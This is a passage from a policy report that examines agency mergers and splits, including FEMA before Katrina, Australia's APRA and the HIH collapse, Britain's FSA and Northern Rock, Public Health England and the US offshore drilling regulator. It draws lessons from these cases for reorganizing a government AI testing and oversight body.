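Officials disagreed about how much money FEMA lost. Brown told Congress that the department had taken $77.9 million over three years, which cut the agency's discretionary budget by 14.8 percent. The department's finance chief admitted taking $25 million from the base budget. Senior officials said the transfers had paid for work that other offices now did, for shared services or for starting up the department. The House committee's breakdown gives some support to both sides. In 2004, for example, $28 million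 was transferred along with the work it paid for, but another $34 million was a general cut to pay for running the department.

The requests that DHS turned down were larger than the sums in dispute. FEMA asked for $100 million for catastrophe planning in 2004 and another $100 million in 2005, mostly for its emergency response teams, and DHS refused both times. An independent FEMA might not have got the money either, because it would still have needed approval from the White House budget office, which also rejected some of FEMA's requests.

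Meanwhile, experienced staff were leaving FEMA. When Hurricane Katrina struck, the agency had about 500 vacancies, and eight of its ten regional directors were acting directors. The heads of its preparedness, response and recovery divisions had all left since 2003. An ageing workforce was one reason for the vacancies, but a senior FEMA official also said the agency could not afford to fill empty posts after paying its contributions to the department.

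The emergency response teams suffered most. Soon after September 2001 each had 125 to 175 members, and they held three or four major exercises. By 2005 each had about 25 members and no money for exercises. FEMA's senior field officers warned Brown in a June 2004 memo that the teams were "unprepared," and Brown later said he could not get the funds. The team that went to New Orleans had never trained together.

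Planning was also late. In 2004, federal, state and local officials rehearsed their response to a fictional "Hurricane Pam" that closely resembled Katrina, but the resulting plans were still incomplete drafts when Katrina hit on 29 August 2005. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands lacked basic necessities for almost a week.

### How much of the failure came from the merger

Neither inquiry estimated how much the merger contributed to the failure. The Senate committee named four main causes: officials ignored long-standing warnings, made poor decisions just before and after the storm, relied on systems that failed, and did not lead effectively. It did not list the merger. Its chapter on FEMA found "no evidence that the merger itself was indeed the problem" and blamed the department's leaders for decisions they made after the merger. The House committee was harsher, concluding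 that the state of FEMA's staffing, training and organization had made a poor performance "all but inevitable" in a disaster of that size. It also reported that emergency managers believed separating preparedness from FEMA had weakened the agency, but it did not quite endorse their view.

There were other causes. Brown and most of his senior aides had little or no experience of emergencies before they joined FEMA, and during the storm Brown refused to work through the chain of command. He was already at FEMA before the merger, having been acting deputy director since 2001. Ridge later wrote that he had asked the White House to replace Brown and that it had refused.

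State and city officials also failed. Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, warned Bush that the storm would overwhelm the state but did not specifically ask for help moving the tens of thousands of people who had no transport. The New Orleans fire department owned no boats and the police owned five. Many of the city's buses ended up under water.

No change at FEMA could have made the levees safe by August 2005. People had known for 40 years that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, and government analysts warned in the days before landfall that the levees might break. The Senate committee also concluded that FEMA had never been able to handle a catastrophe as large as Hurricane Katrina, even as an independent agency. Without the merger, FEMA would probably have coped better but still failed.

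Even so, the Senate committee gave the merger too little blame by separating it from the decisions that followed. The Homeland Security Act let the secretary rearrange the department's parts, and the Congressional Research Service counts nine uses of that power. No secretary could have moved FEMA's grants to another office if FEMA had remained independent. The committee's two leaders, Susan Collins and Joe Lieberman, had also sponsored legislation to create the department, which gave them some reason to defend it. Additional views published with *Hurricane Katrina* argued instead that FEMA had to be independent again to stop the department from taking its budget for other work.

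The best evidence for the committee's position is the Coast Guard, which joined DHS in the same merger and performed so well during Hurricane Katrina that the inquiry held a hearing on its success. The law already required DHS to keep the Coast Guard as a distinct entity and barred the department from moving its assets or functions elsewhere without new legislation. FEMA was not protected from the secretary's reorganization power until after Katrina.

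This comparison suggests that a merger is less dangerous to an agency if the law stops its new superiors from taking it apart. It doesn't prove this, because the Coast Guard also planned and trained for disasters and let its officers on the scene make decisions, which may explain the difference. Congress could give CAISSI similar legal protection if it ever moved the centre to the NSA. The law would have to protect the centre's budget as well as its duties, since FEMA's response teams kept their formal role but could no longer afford to train.

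The merger was probably a major cause of FEMA's decline but a much smaller cause of the disaster. The timing should worry anyone planning to reorganize in a crisis. Katrina came 30 months after the merger, halfway through even GAO's shortest estimate, and FEMA's capacity had not begun to recover because the department was still moving its work around. At DHS, as at the Finnish newspapers, one change led to another, and each new change could start another dip, whereas the usual picture of a dip followed by a recovery assumes a single reorganization.

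Government Technology's *Hurricane Katrina Report and Recommendations Pass Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee* reported that the Senate committee wanted another reorganization, which would dissolve FEMA and build a stronger authority inside DHS. Congress kept FEMA. In 2025 GAO added the delivery of federal disaster assistance to its high-risk list, so two decades of further reform have not resolved the problems.

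### The Transportation Security Administration

TSA had an easier job in one respect, because it started with almost nothing to merge. Before the attacks, private companies working for the airlines screened passengers, and usually paid their screeners little more than the minimum wage. The law of 19 November 2001 gave the new agency one year to put federal screeners in US commercial airports. It had one employee, its head, in December and 13 employees in January, according to Chief Learning Officer's *Transportation Security Administration*.

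GAO (2002) found that by 13 July TSA had hired only 2,475 of the 33,000 screeners it then expected to need. TSA still met the deadline, with more than 44,000 screeners, according to Government Executive's *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them* (2002). To do so, it hired about 2,250 people a week for the last four months. The one exception to the federal takeover was an experiment in which five airports kept private screeners under government supervision.

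Several things made this possible. Congress had freed TSA from the federal hiring rules, so it could recruit like a private company, as Government Executive's *Security Sweep* (2003) explains. A contractor, NCS Pearson, already had assessment centres across the country and did most of the recruiting. The job did not require rare skills, and TSA could choose from 1.4 million candidates. The handover was also gradual. Federal screeners started at Baltimore-Washington airport in April, and training teams then moved from airport to airport while the old companies kept screening passengers elsewhere.

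Setting up TSA quickly was expensive. The recruiting contract alone was worth $103.4 million when TSA awarded it, according to Book, in *Quest*, and press reports of waste later led two senators to ask for an investigation. The inspector general's review, DHS OIG (2005), noted that TSA had begun with only a few staff, no experience of recruiting on this scale and no established requirements for managing the project. McHale told the Partnership that junior officials had each handled contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that TSA ended up with "contractors supervising contractors supervising contractors." At the time, CBS News reported the complaint that meeting the deadline had cost far more than it should have.

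The deadline also required only that federal screeners be in place. Each had more than 100 hours of training, but the hiring figures don't measure whether they were better at finding weapons than the screeners they replaced. An AI oversight body whose founders promised a certain number of model tests by a certain date could likewise meet its target and still miss the dangerous models.

A single task is easier than a merger mainly because everyone can see what to do first. TSA's managers knew that screeners had to be in the airports by 19 November and could put off almost everything else. Ridge's managers had to protect the country, respond to emergencies and combine 22 agencies at the same time, and when the terrorist threat rose, nobody worked on the purchasing system. TSA also had no established staff defending old routines and no older duties that might be neglected.

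The merger also slowed TSA down. The agency had taken a year to put screeners in 429 airports, and its managers had plans for the second, third and fourth years. But in March 2003 it moved from the Department of Transportation to DHS. McHale estimated that the move delayed all of those plans by at least twelve months, because TSA now had new superiors, more congressional committees to answer to and new problems with funding. This is one official's recollection, but it is unusually direct evidence of how much a transfer can delay an agency's work.

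A government that needs new AI oversight capacity quickly could copy parts of this. It could give a new team one urgent task, such as testing every advanced model for hacking ability, set a deadline, and exempt the team from the usual hiring rules. It could also keep the existing testers in place until the new ones arrive. But it could not copy the mass recruitment, because AI evaluators are scarce, whereas TSA could train a screener in a few weeks.

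## What happened when financial regulators were merged and split

A prudential regulator checks that banks, insurers and pension funds are sound enough to keep their promises to customers. It sets rules, such as how much capital a firm must hold. It also looks for signs of trouble and intervenes when it finds them.

Financial regulation resembles AI oversight more than airport screening or disaster relief does. In both, a fairly small expert staff has to judge large companies that know much more about their own condition than any outsider and can hire away the regulator's best people. Australia, Britain and the United States have merged or split financial regulators since the late 1990s. The Australian merger is the most instructive, because a large insurer collapsed before the new regulator was working properly, and two inquiries then examined how the regulator had handled it.

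### The merger in Australia

In 1997 an inquiry led by the businessman Stan Wallis recommended one prudential regulator for Australia's whole financial sector, and the government agreed. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) opened on 1 July 1998. Padula (2004), in *The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, HIH and the NAB (A)*, lists what went into it: the Insurance and Superannuation Commission, the central bank's supervisors, and nine smaller state and federal bodies. (Superannuation is the Australian term for pension saving.)

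This case shows that governments can reorganize regulators without a crisis. There was no emergency in 1997, and APRA's leaders still described supervision in 1999–2000 as "relatively uneventful." The timing fit the advice that governments should wait for a calm period.

The merger still took up much of the managers' attention. During the first year they relocated the head office, combined staff from different organizations and set new terms of employment. The 80 staff from the state bodies arrived a year after APRA opened, and the full structure was not in place until August 1999. Graeme Thompson, the first chief executive, later testified that organizational and industrial questions had taken up almost all his attention in late 1998 and most of 1999. He still thought this had been the right use of his time, but he admitted that he had run APRA for about 18 months before he knew what a prudential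 margin was (an extra sum that an insurer sets aside in case claims cost more than expected).

Meanwhile, staff were leaving. The insurance commission's headquarters were in Canberra and APRA's were in Sydney, so some insurance supervisors had to choose between moving and resigning. According to John Laker, who became APRA's chairman in 2003, the 11 old bodies had about 550 people working on prudential supervision and its support services, but by March 2001 APRA had fewer than 400 (*Rebuilding after the inferno*, Super Review, 2005). Only 45 percent of the people who had come from the old bodies were still there, which works out to a loss of roughly a quarter of them each year.

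Some of this was deliberate. Financial firms paid for APRA through levies, and they wanted a "Wallis dividend," meaning that one regulator should cost less than the old ones combined. Taylor (2005), in *Looking back to move forward*, reported Laker as saying that the savings came, mostly in support services, but that APRA also lost experienced front-line supervisors and risk specialists. Insurance supervision was hit hardest. According to the Australian Financial Review's *Why this was Australia’s most significant corporate collapse* (2022), the government shed most of the insurance commission's enforcement staff when it abolished the commission, and APRA's board had no major figure from the insurance industry until 2001.

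The formula for transition loss gives a rough estimate of the work APRA lost. If its headcount fell from 550 to 400 in a straight line over 32 months, APRA lost 4.4 months of the old bodies' normal work. Headcount was not due to pass 550 again until the first half of 2005, and if it also rose in a straight line, APRA lost more than six further months of work during the recovery. These estimates are too high if some of the support staff who left were unnecessary, but they probably miss more work than that if new recruits could not do what a supervisor with fifteen years in insurance could do.

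APRA also chose an unusually ambitious design. Tom Karp, who ran one of its main divisions, told Padula that most other merged regulators "just put the different sectors together under one roof." APRA instead divided firms by complexity. One division supervised large groups, whether banks or insurers, and another supervised smaller firms with only one kind of business, so an analyst might examine an insurer one day and a bank the next.

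There was a good reason to combine banking and insurance supervisors, since large groups increasingly sold both products. But staff then had to supervise industries they did not know, while colleagues who knew those industries were resigning. An AI oversight body would take a similar risk if it merged its biologists and security testers into general-purpose teams.

### The collapse of HIH

HIH was Australia's second-largest general insurer, selling most kinds of insurance other than life insurance. For years it had charged too little and set aside too little for future claims. It had also expanded into Britain and the United States, where it lost a great deal of money. By early 1999 it had bought a rival, FAI, for about A$300 million without properly examining FAI's finances.

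APRA first suspected a problem at HIH in March or April 2000 and began asking detailed questions in August. By September, the team responsible for HIH had three of the eight analysts it needed, and two of them were not fully able to do the job. The manager above them, Craig Thorburn, had little experience of supervising general insurers and spent 15 weeks of that year at conferences and meetings overseas. Thorburn met HIH in October, accepted its figures without question and sent APRA's board a reassuring report.

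In December, Thorburn received a review of HIH that the accountants Ernst & Young had written for a worried bank. It described the company's finances as "delicately poised." Thorburn skimmed the summary before leaving on another trip and took the phrase to mean that HIH was about to change direction. He passed the report to Karp, who read it in February.

On 1 March 2001 the Australian regulator APRA formally asked the insurer HIH why APRA should not appoint an inspector. Two weeks later HIH was in provisional liquidation, with a shortfall of between A$3.6 billion and A$5.3 billion. Disabled policyholders stopped receiving the payments they lived on, and builders who had lost their cover put almost A$2 billion of construction on hold, according to the Australian Treasury's *Aftermath of the HIH collapse*. APRA limited the damage by helping to arrange sales of HIH's business, and other insurers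 took over the policies of more than 90 percent of HIH's customers just before or soon after the collapse.

### Slow, but unable to prevent it

In October 2001, APRA asked John Palmer, the recently retired head of Canada's financial regulator, to review its performance. Insurance News' *APRA bolstered by its own inquiry* reports that Palmer's review stayed confidential until the Royal Commission on HIH received it in evidence. Palmer criticized APRA for failing to recognize or respond to HIH's problems, but he concluded that it could not have intervened much before September 2000, when it was already too late to make much difference.

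The Royal Commission, under Justice Neville Owen, reached similar conclusions in April 2003. Owen found that APRA "missed many warning signs, was slow to act," and misjudged some vital matters. The Australian Treasury's *Report of the HIH Royal Commission* (2003) quotes him as writing that APRA's work "fell short of that which the community was entitled to expect." But he also found that APRA did not cause or contribute to HIH's collapse and could not have prevented it.

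These findings are consistent because most of HIH's losses predated APRA's mistakes. The billions were missing mainly because HIH had never set aside enough money for claims, and it was paying old claims out of new premiums. The Australian Treasury's *The rise and fall of HIH Insurance Group* shows that HIH's share price peaked in July 1997, a year before APRA opened. A well-staffed regulator in 2000 would have discovered the shortfall sooner but could not have covered it.

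The takeover of FAI is harder to reconcile with the second finding. APRA approved the deal in its first few months, when its managers were busy with the regulatory merger, and the Treasury counts the purchase among the major causes of HIH's collapse. Still, blocking it would probably not have saved HIH, whose British and American businesses lost about A$2.4 billion, roughly eight times what FAI cost. The old insurance commission might well have approved the takeover too, since in 1995 it let HIH buy another insurer despite misgivings in the reports on that deal.

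The Royal Commission's second finding was that APRA could not have prevented HIH's failure, but its slow response may still have hurt people who bought HIH policies in the company's last months. They might have gone elsewhere if APRA had acted sooner. APRA disputed this at the time, arguing that early action would have hurt policyholders by preventing the sales to other insurers. APRA was defending itself, but the sales did protect many people.

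### How much the merger contributed

According to Owen, APRA was handicapped by a new system of supervision, the relocation, heavy staff losses and the loss of general insurance skills. All of these came from the merger or from decisions made in carrying it out. Owen treated APRA as essentially still in transition for the 32 months from July 1998 until HIH collapsed. Insurance Times reported that the commission's senior counsel, Wayne Martin, alleged that APRA had missed at least 17 opportunities in the last two years of that period, although this was not one of Owen's findings.

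Other causes would have existed without the merger. The law on general insurance dated from 1973 and gave the regulator few ways to intervene early. APRA's board thought its only effective power was to appoint an inspector, which would frighten investors and might destroy the company. Laker called this "the thermonuclear option." The law did allow milder measures, such as asking for an independent actuarial review, but the staff saw no need for them. APRA's powers also covered only HIH's licensed Australian insurers, so it could not legally demand private information about the whole group.

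APRA had also inherited some bad habits. Karp remembered that the insurance commission left companies alone if they met the basic requirements. Defeats in court had made its staff reluctant to use their powers. The central bank had supervised banks by informally signaling its disapproval, which worked because banks were mostly honest and faced much stricter rules. APRA applied this trusting approach to large insurers, including HIH, which lied to it.

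Godfrey (2006), in *HIH Case Study*, gives a third explanation, which falls between blaming the merger and blaming what APRA inherited. Godfrey, a senior manager at APRA giving a personal view, thought that APRA, once established, had been too slow to see that it needed insurance experts and to hire them. Such neglect is more likely in a merger, because managers have so much else to do, but it is not inevitable.

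The merger was probably a major reason for APRA's slow response to HIH, though it did not cause the company to fail. The best evidence is that only three of the team's eight analysts were at work on one of the country's largest insurers, a shortage that old laws and polite habits cannot explain. It is less certain whether the insurance commission would have done better. It was timid, but its staff knew the industry and had dealt with problems at FAI before.

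For AI oversight, the most worrying part of this case is that the government did choose a calm time to reorganize. A calm period only helps if it lasts as long as the transition, which took more than two and a half years at this body of several hundred staff. A small testing centre should finish a transition sooner, but it may not have even one calm year in which to do it.

### Rebuilding APRA

The collapse of HIH prompted Australia to strengthen its regulator. Ministers had been consulting on a new insurance law since 1998, according to the Australian Treasury's *Speech to the APRA General Insurance Reform Conference, Sydney* (2001). Parliament passed it in September 2001, six months after the collapse, and it took effect in July 2002. This fits the theory of policy windows, which predicts that a crisis can help a reform pass if it has already been prepared.

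APRA took longer to rebuild its staff. Money Management reported that APRA had 525 employees by its 2004 annual report, and it had money for about 570 by mid-2005, so it needed around seven years to return to its predecessors' staffing level. Laker told the Australian House of Representatives' *Review of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority* (2004) that a comparison with foreign regulators had found APRA's teams for large institutions under-resourced and relatively inexperienced. APRA was hiring from industry and had begun training junior staff to specialize again.

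In July 2003, on Owen's advice, the government reorganized APRA again, replacing its first board with three full-time executives. Bailey (2003) explains in *Report of the Royal Commission into HIH Insurance* that the board had stood between the chief executive and the treasurer, who appointed the chief executive, and that this confused the lines of responsibility. Owen did not want to undo the merger, and APRA kept its combined remit. But it gradually abandoned the design that had made it unusual. Simpkins (2019) reported in *APRA restructures, switches up leadership team* that it set up separate divisions for banking, insurance and superannuation in 2019.

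The merged regulator, APRA, eventually did well. Australia came through the 2008 global financial crisis in good shape, and the Treasury's history of the HIH collapse attributes this partly to APRA's tougher supervision.

But much of that improvement came from a better law, more money and a more suspicious attitude, all of which the government could have given the old insurance commission without a merger. APRA also had time to develop. Laker said in 2010 that it had used the country's benign economy in the early and middle 2000s to build a strong regulator. It had also learned from a failure that was large but did not threaten the whole financial system. APRA's first chairman, Jeffrey Carmichael, called Australia proof of the "Old Regulator's Prayer," which asks God for a failure, but a small one. A government cannot plan on its regulators' failures being limited in this way.

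### Britain's Financial Services Authority and Northern Rock

Britain was building a merged regulator in the same years. The government announced the Financial Services Authority (FSA) in 1997, moved banking supervision to it from the Bank of England in 1998, and gave it full legal powers at the end of 2001. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) describes two insurers that got into serious trouble before the merger was complete. Equitable Life closed to new business in 2000 because it could not pay the pensions it had guaranteed, and an audit found that FSA departments had failed to communicate. Independent Insurance closed in 2001, and critics called the FSA too passive. The resemblance to HIH suggests that the merger may have weakened supervision, but nobody investigated its effects as thoroughly as Owen investigated APRA.

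The better-documented failure was the run on Northern Rock in September 2007, the first on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, had grown fast by borrowing on the wholesale money markets instead of relying on savers' deposits. When lending in those markets fell sharply, it needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and its customers queued to withdraw their money. The government nationalized it in early 2008.

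The FSA had its internal auditors examine how it had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007, and they found very little contact. Supervisors held eight regular review meetings with the bank, none of them in 2005. Five took place on a single day, and two were by telephone. Northern Rock had seven of these meetings in 2007, compared with an average of 43 for the five largest retail banks.

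The auditors also described an unsettled organization:

- Until June 2006, a department that mainly supervised insurers was responsible for Northern Rock.
- A reorganization then gave the bank to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group.
- In February 2007 it finally joined other banks, by which time its risky way of doing business was well established.

Three heads of department were responsible for Northern Rock in those 32 months, and none of them met its senior management. According to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock*, the audit found high turnover and too few staff. However, The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* notes that the manager and lead associate on the case provided some continuity. It adds that the division was also busy with several large takeovers and new international rules on bank capital.

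The dates suggest that the reorganizations did only limited damage. The worst decision came in February 2006, four months before the first reorganization in the audit, when an FSA panel put Northern Rock under the lightest form of supervision and extended the time between full reviews from two years to three. The panel had no serious financial analysis because the FSA did not require any. Insurance specialists were already supervising the bank by then, and the second reorganization corrected this. The reorganizations did not cause the mistake, but they probably made senior staff less likely to notice it.

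A rival explanation is that the FSA was weak because of its policy. In 2011 it published *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland*, a report on a much larger bank that the government had rescued in 2008. In passages quoted in *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury Mark Hoban MP*, the FSA blamed its overall approach rather than the way it had applied that approach to the bank. It also blamed political pressure for "light touch" regulation. According to The Independent, the FSA concluded that its senior leaders had felt they needed to reassure politicians that they were not heavy-handed.

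This explanation suited both the FSA, which could share the blame with politicians, and Hoban, a Conservative minister, who could blame the previous Labour government. It is still persuasive for the Royal Bank of Scotland, but it explains less about Northern Rock, because the FSA supervised other big banks much more closely under the same policy. Light-touch regulation made it acceptable to trust a bank's managers, and poor supervision then meant hardly anyone at the FSA was talking to them.

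The FSA also maintained that proper supervision might not have changed the outcome. Owen, an independent judge, made a similar finding about APRA, but the FSA was assessing its own supervision. The Treasury Select Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008) held the bank's directors mainly responsible for its difficulties, but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty.

### Changing the British system during and after the crisis

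The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA shared responsibility for financial stability in Britain. The NAO's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* reports that they noticed in 2004 that they were poorly prepared to deal with a failing bank, but did not make preparing for one a priority. In January 2008, a committee of MPs concluded that the arrangements between the three had failed significantly and lacked clear leadership.

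Even so, it advised against dismantling them. It recommended giving one authority new powers over failing banks and appointing a new deputy governor at the Bank of England to take charge of financial stability. It opposed giving the FSA these powers because it thought the system needed some "creative tension." The proposal, made during the crisis, would have added oversight without breaking up the FSA, which was supervising the banks.

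The FSA first strengthened its own supervision. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Moves To Enhance Supervision* describes a March 2008 programme that expanded the FSA's team of risk specialists, improved supervisors' training and involved senior managers more in supervising large firms. In 2009, with the crisis still under way, the FSA also reorganized, putting several risk functions in a new division and combining its supervision of retail and wholesale firms, according to *FSA expects final operational changes by October*. By December 2011 it was calling itself "a different organisation," with more resources and better skills, according to Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS*. The FSA was judging itself, but if its assessment is even roughly right, Britain got a good part of the improvement from the existing body.

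A new government had already announced in 2010 that it would abolish the FSA, and the change took effect in April 2013. Supervision of banks and insurers went back to the Bank of England, under a new Prudential Regulation Authority, and a separate Financial Conduct Authority began regulating how firms treat their customers. The argument for the split was that the FSA, as a single regulator, had paid too much attention to conduct and too little to whether banks were sound, as it had itself admitted.

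The government took almost three years to replace the FSA, far longer than the United States took to open its homeland security department. The worst of the banking crisis was over, and the FSA kept supervising until its successors were ready. The drawback of such a long handover is that the old body's staff know for years that it will close. It also makes the benefits of the reorganization hard to measure, because the FSA had already changed so much by 2013.

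### The American transfers of July 2011

The United States set a fixed date for reorganizing its financial regulators. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had supervised several of the savings institutions that failed in 2008, including Washington Mutual. Three existing bank regulators took over its duties on 21 July 2011. A new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened the same day and took over consumer protection work from several agencies.

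Moving the savings institutions to the bank regulators was the easier half of this reform. Those regulators already examined banks and had working offices, computers and rules. They were absorbing a weaker agency, and most of their own staff could carry on as before. APRA, by contrast, had to merge 11 bodies while designing a new way of supervising.

The consumer bureau opened on schedule but could not use all its powers. The law withheld its new authority over nonbank lenders until it had a director, and Senate Republicans refused to confirm one unless Congress changed the bureau's structure. President Obama made a temporary appointment without the Senate in January 2012. Setting up the bureau therefore took about 18 months, the last six because of the dispute over a director rather than hiring or office space. A bill that creates an AI oversight body could avoid this delay by letting an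 acting head use every power from the first day.

### The cases compared

| Case | Timing against the crisis | Staff loss | Parallel running | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Australia: merger into APRA, 1998** | Calm period; HIH collapsed 32 months later | From about 550 to under 400; more than half of the inherited staff left | None, though the state bodies joined a year later | APRA responded too slowly but could not have saved HIH |
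| **Britain: Northern Rock moved between FSA teams, 2006–07** | Just before the crisis | High turnover; three heads of department in 32 months | None, but two key staff stayed on the case | The FSA missed the danger, mainly because of a decision made before the moves |
| **Britain: FSA split, 2010–13** | After the worst of the crisis | Staff passed to the successors; losses unclear | None, but the FSA worked until the handover | Orderly handover; benefits hard to separate from earlier improvements |
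| **United States: thrift regulator absorbed, 2011** | Almost three years after the worst failures | Staff passed to existing regulators; losses unclear | None, but a year's notice | Duties moved on the planned date |
| **United States: consumer bureau created, 2011** | Almost three years after the worst failures | New body, partly staffed from older agencies | None for the transferred work | Opened on time, without full powers for six months |

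## Other reorganizations made in mid-crisis, and studies of many at once

Most of the financial regulators were reorganized before a crisis or after the worst of it, but governments have also reorganized oversight bodies during an emergency. In August 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government announced that it would abolish Public Health England. In 2010, the US Department of the Interior began breaking up its offshore drilling regulator while oil was still pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. Single cases like these are hard to learn from because nobody can know how the old body would have performed. Researchers have come closer to measuring the effects of reorganization by comparing many merged hospitals with similar unmerged ones.

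### Abolishing Public Health England

Public Health England (PHE) was an agency of the health department. The Health Foundation's *Abolition of Public Health England* records that it was set up in 2013 and that its duties included preventing ill health, reducing health inequalities and responding to emergencies. On 18 August 2020 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that PHE would merge with two bodies the government had created only months earlier, during the pandemic: NHS Test and Trace, which ran the testing programme, and the Joint Biosecurity Centre, which analysed data on outbreaks. By then more than 49,000 people in England had died from confirmed or suspected Covid-19, according to The King's Fund (2020), a health think tank.

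Hancock wanted to bring the country's health protection experts together and give them more "focus." Supporters of the decision blamed PHE for failing to expand testing in the first weeks of the pandemic. But ministers had set PHE's priorities, and the magazine Prospect pointed out that their top priority for it in 2019 was leaving the European Union, not preparing for a pandemic. PHE also already answered directly to the health secretary. Clare Wenham, a global health researcher, concluded in *A distraction from the biggest public health challenge we have faced* (2020) that PHE was a convenient scapegoat for the government's own failures.

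Critics objected to the timing as much as the motive. Nigel Edwards, who ran the Nuffield Trust, another health think tank, said the change would be "a huge distraction for staff" who should have been preparing for the next stage of the pandemic. The government tried to limit the disruption by making the change in stages. According to The BMJ's *Public Health England is axed in favour of new health protection agency* (2020), a single leadership team would start work at once, and the new agency would not formally operate until the following spring. William Ruckelshaus's plan for the Environmental Protection Agency was similarly staged.

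The handover took longer than planned and lasted through England's deadliest winter of the pandemic. The successor, by then named the UK Health Security Agency, was not fully operational until October 2021, more than 13 months after the announcement.

The death figures cannot show what the reorganization did, because a new variant, a lockdown and the first vaccines all affected them far more. The critics' worry was reasonable, since the first head of Australia's merged financial regulator had admitted to this kind of distraction, but they voiced it within days of the announcement, before any effect on the work could be measured.

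The case is better evidence about why governments reorganize in a crisis. A minister whose agency has just failed in public has an obvious reason to abolish it, whether or not its structure caused the failure. A minister whose AI testing centre had missed a dangerous model would have the same reason. Before any reorganization was announced, it would be worth asking what the new structure would have done differently, and whether ministers had asked the old body to do that work and paid for it. In this case, the King's Fund was surprised by the decision and saw many risks in it, but within weeks it was arguing that the priority was to make the new agency work.

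### The American offshore drilling regulator

The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, used to lease the seabed to oil companies, collect the revenue and police the companies' safety. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 people, and the well leaked for 87 days. The department ordered the agency's break-up on 19 May and, according to OpenTheBooks, announced a new name on 18 June, while the well was still leaking. It moved revenue collection to a separate office, then in October 2011 split the rest into one bureau for leasing and another for safety, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

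There was a good case for changing the structure. A board that reviewed offshore safety for the department found that the agency's interest in developing oil fields might have come at the expense of the environment. Some environmental staff told the board that managers had changed or played down staff findings to speed up drilling, a problem that more money would not have fixed.

The department also made the transition less dangerous by suspending some offshore drilling, mainly in deep water, while it worked on its reforms. This is a useful precedent for the waiting period that Dario Amodei has proposed for AI developers, although CAISSI, unlike the Interior Department, could not order such a suspension itself.

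In June 2011 Frank Rusco, a GAO director, told a House committee that GAO doubted the department could keep up its oversight while reorganizing (Rusco (2011), in *Oil And Gas*). The department later met most of its reorganization deadlines. But GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) found that the department still had trouble hiring and training staff, and that its database lacked correction dates for about half of the violations inspectors had found.

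A more thorough audit came almost six years after the spill. By then BSEE was in the middle of a second restructuring, which it had begun in October 2013 to fix what the first had left undone. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found limited progress on investigations and enforcement, and a step backwards on environmental protection:

- **Investigations.** BSEE still relied on guidance written before the spill, although reviewers had criticized it in 2010 for saying too little about planning and evidence. Under this guidance, the job of looking for trends in accidents belonged to a board that no longer existed.
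- **Environmental protection.** In 2011 BSEE had made its environmental staff report to headquarters, to protect them from regional managers who wanted to approve drilling. It reversed this in February 2015, and the head of the programme told GAO that he did not know why. Nine of the programme's 30 posts were vacant, although it had $7.1 million in unspent funds.
- **Enforcement.** BSEE still had no criteria for when to warn a company and when to fine it.

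Oil companies also took BSEE's new investigations unit, whose investigators came from law enforcement, for a criminal police force. An internal evaluation noted that companies might feel they had to consult lawyers before answering the unit's questions, which would make it harder to find out why an accident had happened. An AI testing centre might have the same problem if it took on mandatory testing.

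Most of these weaknesses existed before the reorganization, which neither caused nor fixed them. Splitting an agency separates people whose interests conflict, but someone still has to write the new manual. Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff* describes a similar failure. BSEE spent four years developing a way to direct inspections at the riskiest platforms, made little use of what its experienced regional staff knew, and had to stop the trial in 2016.

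The second restructuring delayed outside scrutiny. In January 2015 the department's inspector general suspended a review of BSEE's investigations to give BSEE time to finish reorganizing. GAO added the restructuring to its list of high-risk activities in February 2017. It removed offshore oversight from the list in 2021, about eleven years after the spill, because BSEE had carried out reforms. These audits cover procedures, staffing and records, and do not measure whether drilling became safer.

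The split lasted less than 15 years. On 10 July 2026 the Department of the Interior reunited the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration, though revenue collection stays separate. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to the companies and criticizes the split for requiring two sets of managers and computer systems. Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026) reports that critics think the merger undoes one of the main reforms that followed the spill. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official who worked on the response to the spill, thinks that when one body does both jobs, "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm" (E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*). Two days before the order, leading Democrats asked GAO to investigate, according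 to the Office of Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026).

The transition plan looks fairly careful. The old bureaus keep whatever authority they need until the new director takes it over, and the director has nine months to settle the structure. Both measures should limit the loss during the transition. But if Kayyem is right, the new body will remain worse at policing safety indefinitely after the transition ends.

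### Delays after hospital mergers in London

Researchers have studied hospital mergers far more closely than mergers of oversight bodies. In England, public bodies called NHS trusts run hospitals and other local health services. When two trusts merge, managers have to combine them while specialists carry on with work that cannot wait. The same happens when a government merges regulators.

In *All pain and no gain*, Protopsaltis, Fulop and colleagues (2003) examined nine mergers that created new London trusts in 1998 and 1999. Two years later they interviewed 96 people in and around four of these trusts. Several said the merger had delayed the development of services by more than 18 months. Some outlying community services had gone for months with too little management, and the merged hospital trust had still not made its planned changes to emergency and maternity care. Improvements were only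 starting to appear. Naomi Fulop told HSJ (2002), a magazine for health managers, that when the team returned in the third year, managers had regained some control but delays continued.

The mergers were also supposed to save money on management. Hutchings, Allen and colleagues found in *The Process and Impact of Trust Mergers in the National Health Service* (2003) that savings in the first two years fell short of the target.

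The mental health trust suffered least. Before merging, it had handed management of its services to teams in each London borough, and those teams could keep working while the people above them changed. A government planning to move an AI testing centre could likewise give each testing team its own budget and authority first.

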